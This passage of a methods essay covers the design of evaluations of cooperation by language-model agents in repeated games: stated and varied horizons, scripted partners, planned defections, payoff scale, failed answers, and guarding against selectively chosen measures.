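Extra rounds also leave time for cooperation to recover after a defection and provide more evidence about the rule the agent follows. But they lengthen the history in the prompt, so an evaluation should fix the history length and report it. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether cooperation changed because the game went on or because the agent could see more of the history.

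#### State the horizon and vary it

An evaluation should run the same 30-round game with three prompts. The first states that round 30 is the last, the second gives the probability that the game will continue, and the third says nothing about the length. If cooperation drops in round 30 only under the first prompt, the drop must come from knowing which round is last. The report should include the exact wording of the prompts, because Pechon-Elkins and Chun had to withdraw a comparison after finding that their agents had never known which round was last.

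When an evaluation compares games of fixed and random length, both should have the same expected length. *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, a study of human players, compares games of exactly eight rounds with games that continue with probability 7/8 after each round, which also last eight rounds on average. The researchers chose payoffs they expected to produce similar first-round cooperation in both versions, so that later differences would be easier to interpret. To match a fixed game of 30 rounds, the continuation probability should be 29/30. Because the actual length of the random games varies between runs, every model should play the same list of randomly drawn lengths.

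*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) also compares fixed and uncertain horizons, using language models. It defines its main measure as cooperation per round but calculates one overall rate for each model and condition, which can't show whether the horizon affected the first round, the last round or all of them.

Some shorter games should use continuation probabilities on either side of the theoretical thresholds. With the standard payoffs, permanent retaliation can support cooperation when the probability is at least 0.5. But the probability must be above 0.6 for permanent retaliation to be a better choice than always defecting against a partner who is equally likely to use either strategy. Dal Bó and Fréchette use this stricter condition to identify games in which cooperating is less risky. An agent that reasons about the future should cooperate more at 0.8 than at 0.3, while one that follows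 a default may cooperate equally at both. Researchers have to test this separately for each model, since Teo found that only the largest instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 model responded to the type of horizon.

#### Use scripted partners and plan a defection

Self-play can't show how an agent responds to behavior that its copies never produce, so the four scripted partners should be one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that plays tit for tat and one that cooperates at random half the time. The random partner makes it likely that the agent encounters all four outcomes often enough for the evaluation to measure its response to each.

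The tit-for-tat partner should defect once in round 10, regardless of the agent's last move, in half of its games. The other half serve as a comparison. After the defection, the pair may return to cooperation at once, take turns defecting, or end up in mutual defection, depending on whether and how long the agent retaliates. The evaluation can report the share of runs that return to mutual cooperation within five rounds and stay there for at least three.

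Jung and colleagues measured the round of first defection, which can't distinguish these outcomes because all of them may begin with the same lapse. Flipping one of the agent's own moves would show the agent a choice in its history that it never made, so having the script defect is cleaner.

Games with a group target need one more measure, which is how much agents pay after the outcome is settled.

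#### Choose units carefully and keep failed answers separate

If players can reinvest their earnings, contributions should be shares of current wealth, as in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

The size of the payoffs in the prompt also affects cooperation, even though multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves the strategic problem unchanged. When Han and colleagues varied this multiplier from 0.01 to 1,000, Grok 4.20's cooperation ranged from 27 to 91 percent, while Claude Haiku 4.5's ranged only from 37 to 45 percent. The average decline over the ten rounds looked similar at multipliers of 0.01, 1 and 1,000. Scaling the payoffs may affect the level of cooperation more than how it changes over rounds, but an evaluation should test at least two scales before assuming this.

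Unreadable answers should count as missing, not as defections, to avoid false drops in cooperation like the one Kimi K2's empty answers caused. In a word-matching game that Pechon-Elkins and Chun also ran, 35.7 percent of the recorded moves came from cut-off answers. They have since published a record of which moves were valid. An evaluation should report the failure rate for every round. It should also repeat the analysis without any run that contains a failure, because the partner may have responded to the failed move.

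### The risk of choosing a convenient measure

More measures give researchers more chances to find a result they like. Five measures in 15 conditions allow 75 comparisons between two models. Even if the models behave identically, about four of these comparisons would look significant at the usual 5 percent level. Depending on the conclusion they wanted, a researcher could cite a positive slope to call a model "increasingly cooperative" or the mean absolute change to call it unstable.

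Researchers can reduce this risk by fixing the types before they run the games. They need to publish the cutoffs and the order in which they apply them, and include a category for runs that fit no type. The order matters because the example of alternation has a large negative final gap, so a rule that checks for an endgame drop first would mislabel it. Testing the rules on simulated players, including some that choose at random, would show how often the rules assign the wrong type.

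Fixed types can miss unexpected patterns. Hausladen and colleagues list earlier studies of public goods games that left 18.5 to 32 percent of people in categories such as "confused" or "other". Letting the data suggest the groups helped them define the Switchers, but it also left them free to choose the number of groups and states.

Researchers studying language models can look for types in their data and still test them fairly, because they can easily generate new runs. They can use one batch to find patterns and set the cutoffs, then apply the same cutoffs to a second batch. A type that was only an accident of the first batch should become rare or disappear in the second.

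The rule for including models should also be written down before the first game, so that readers can tell the results didn't influence the choice. Han and colleagues tested a sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but reported it only in the supplement because its provider could change the preview version they had used. It was also the only model that matched a single textbook strategy more often as the payoffs grew. They state that the results played no part in the decision, and they published the data for all six models.
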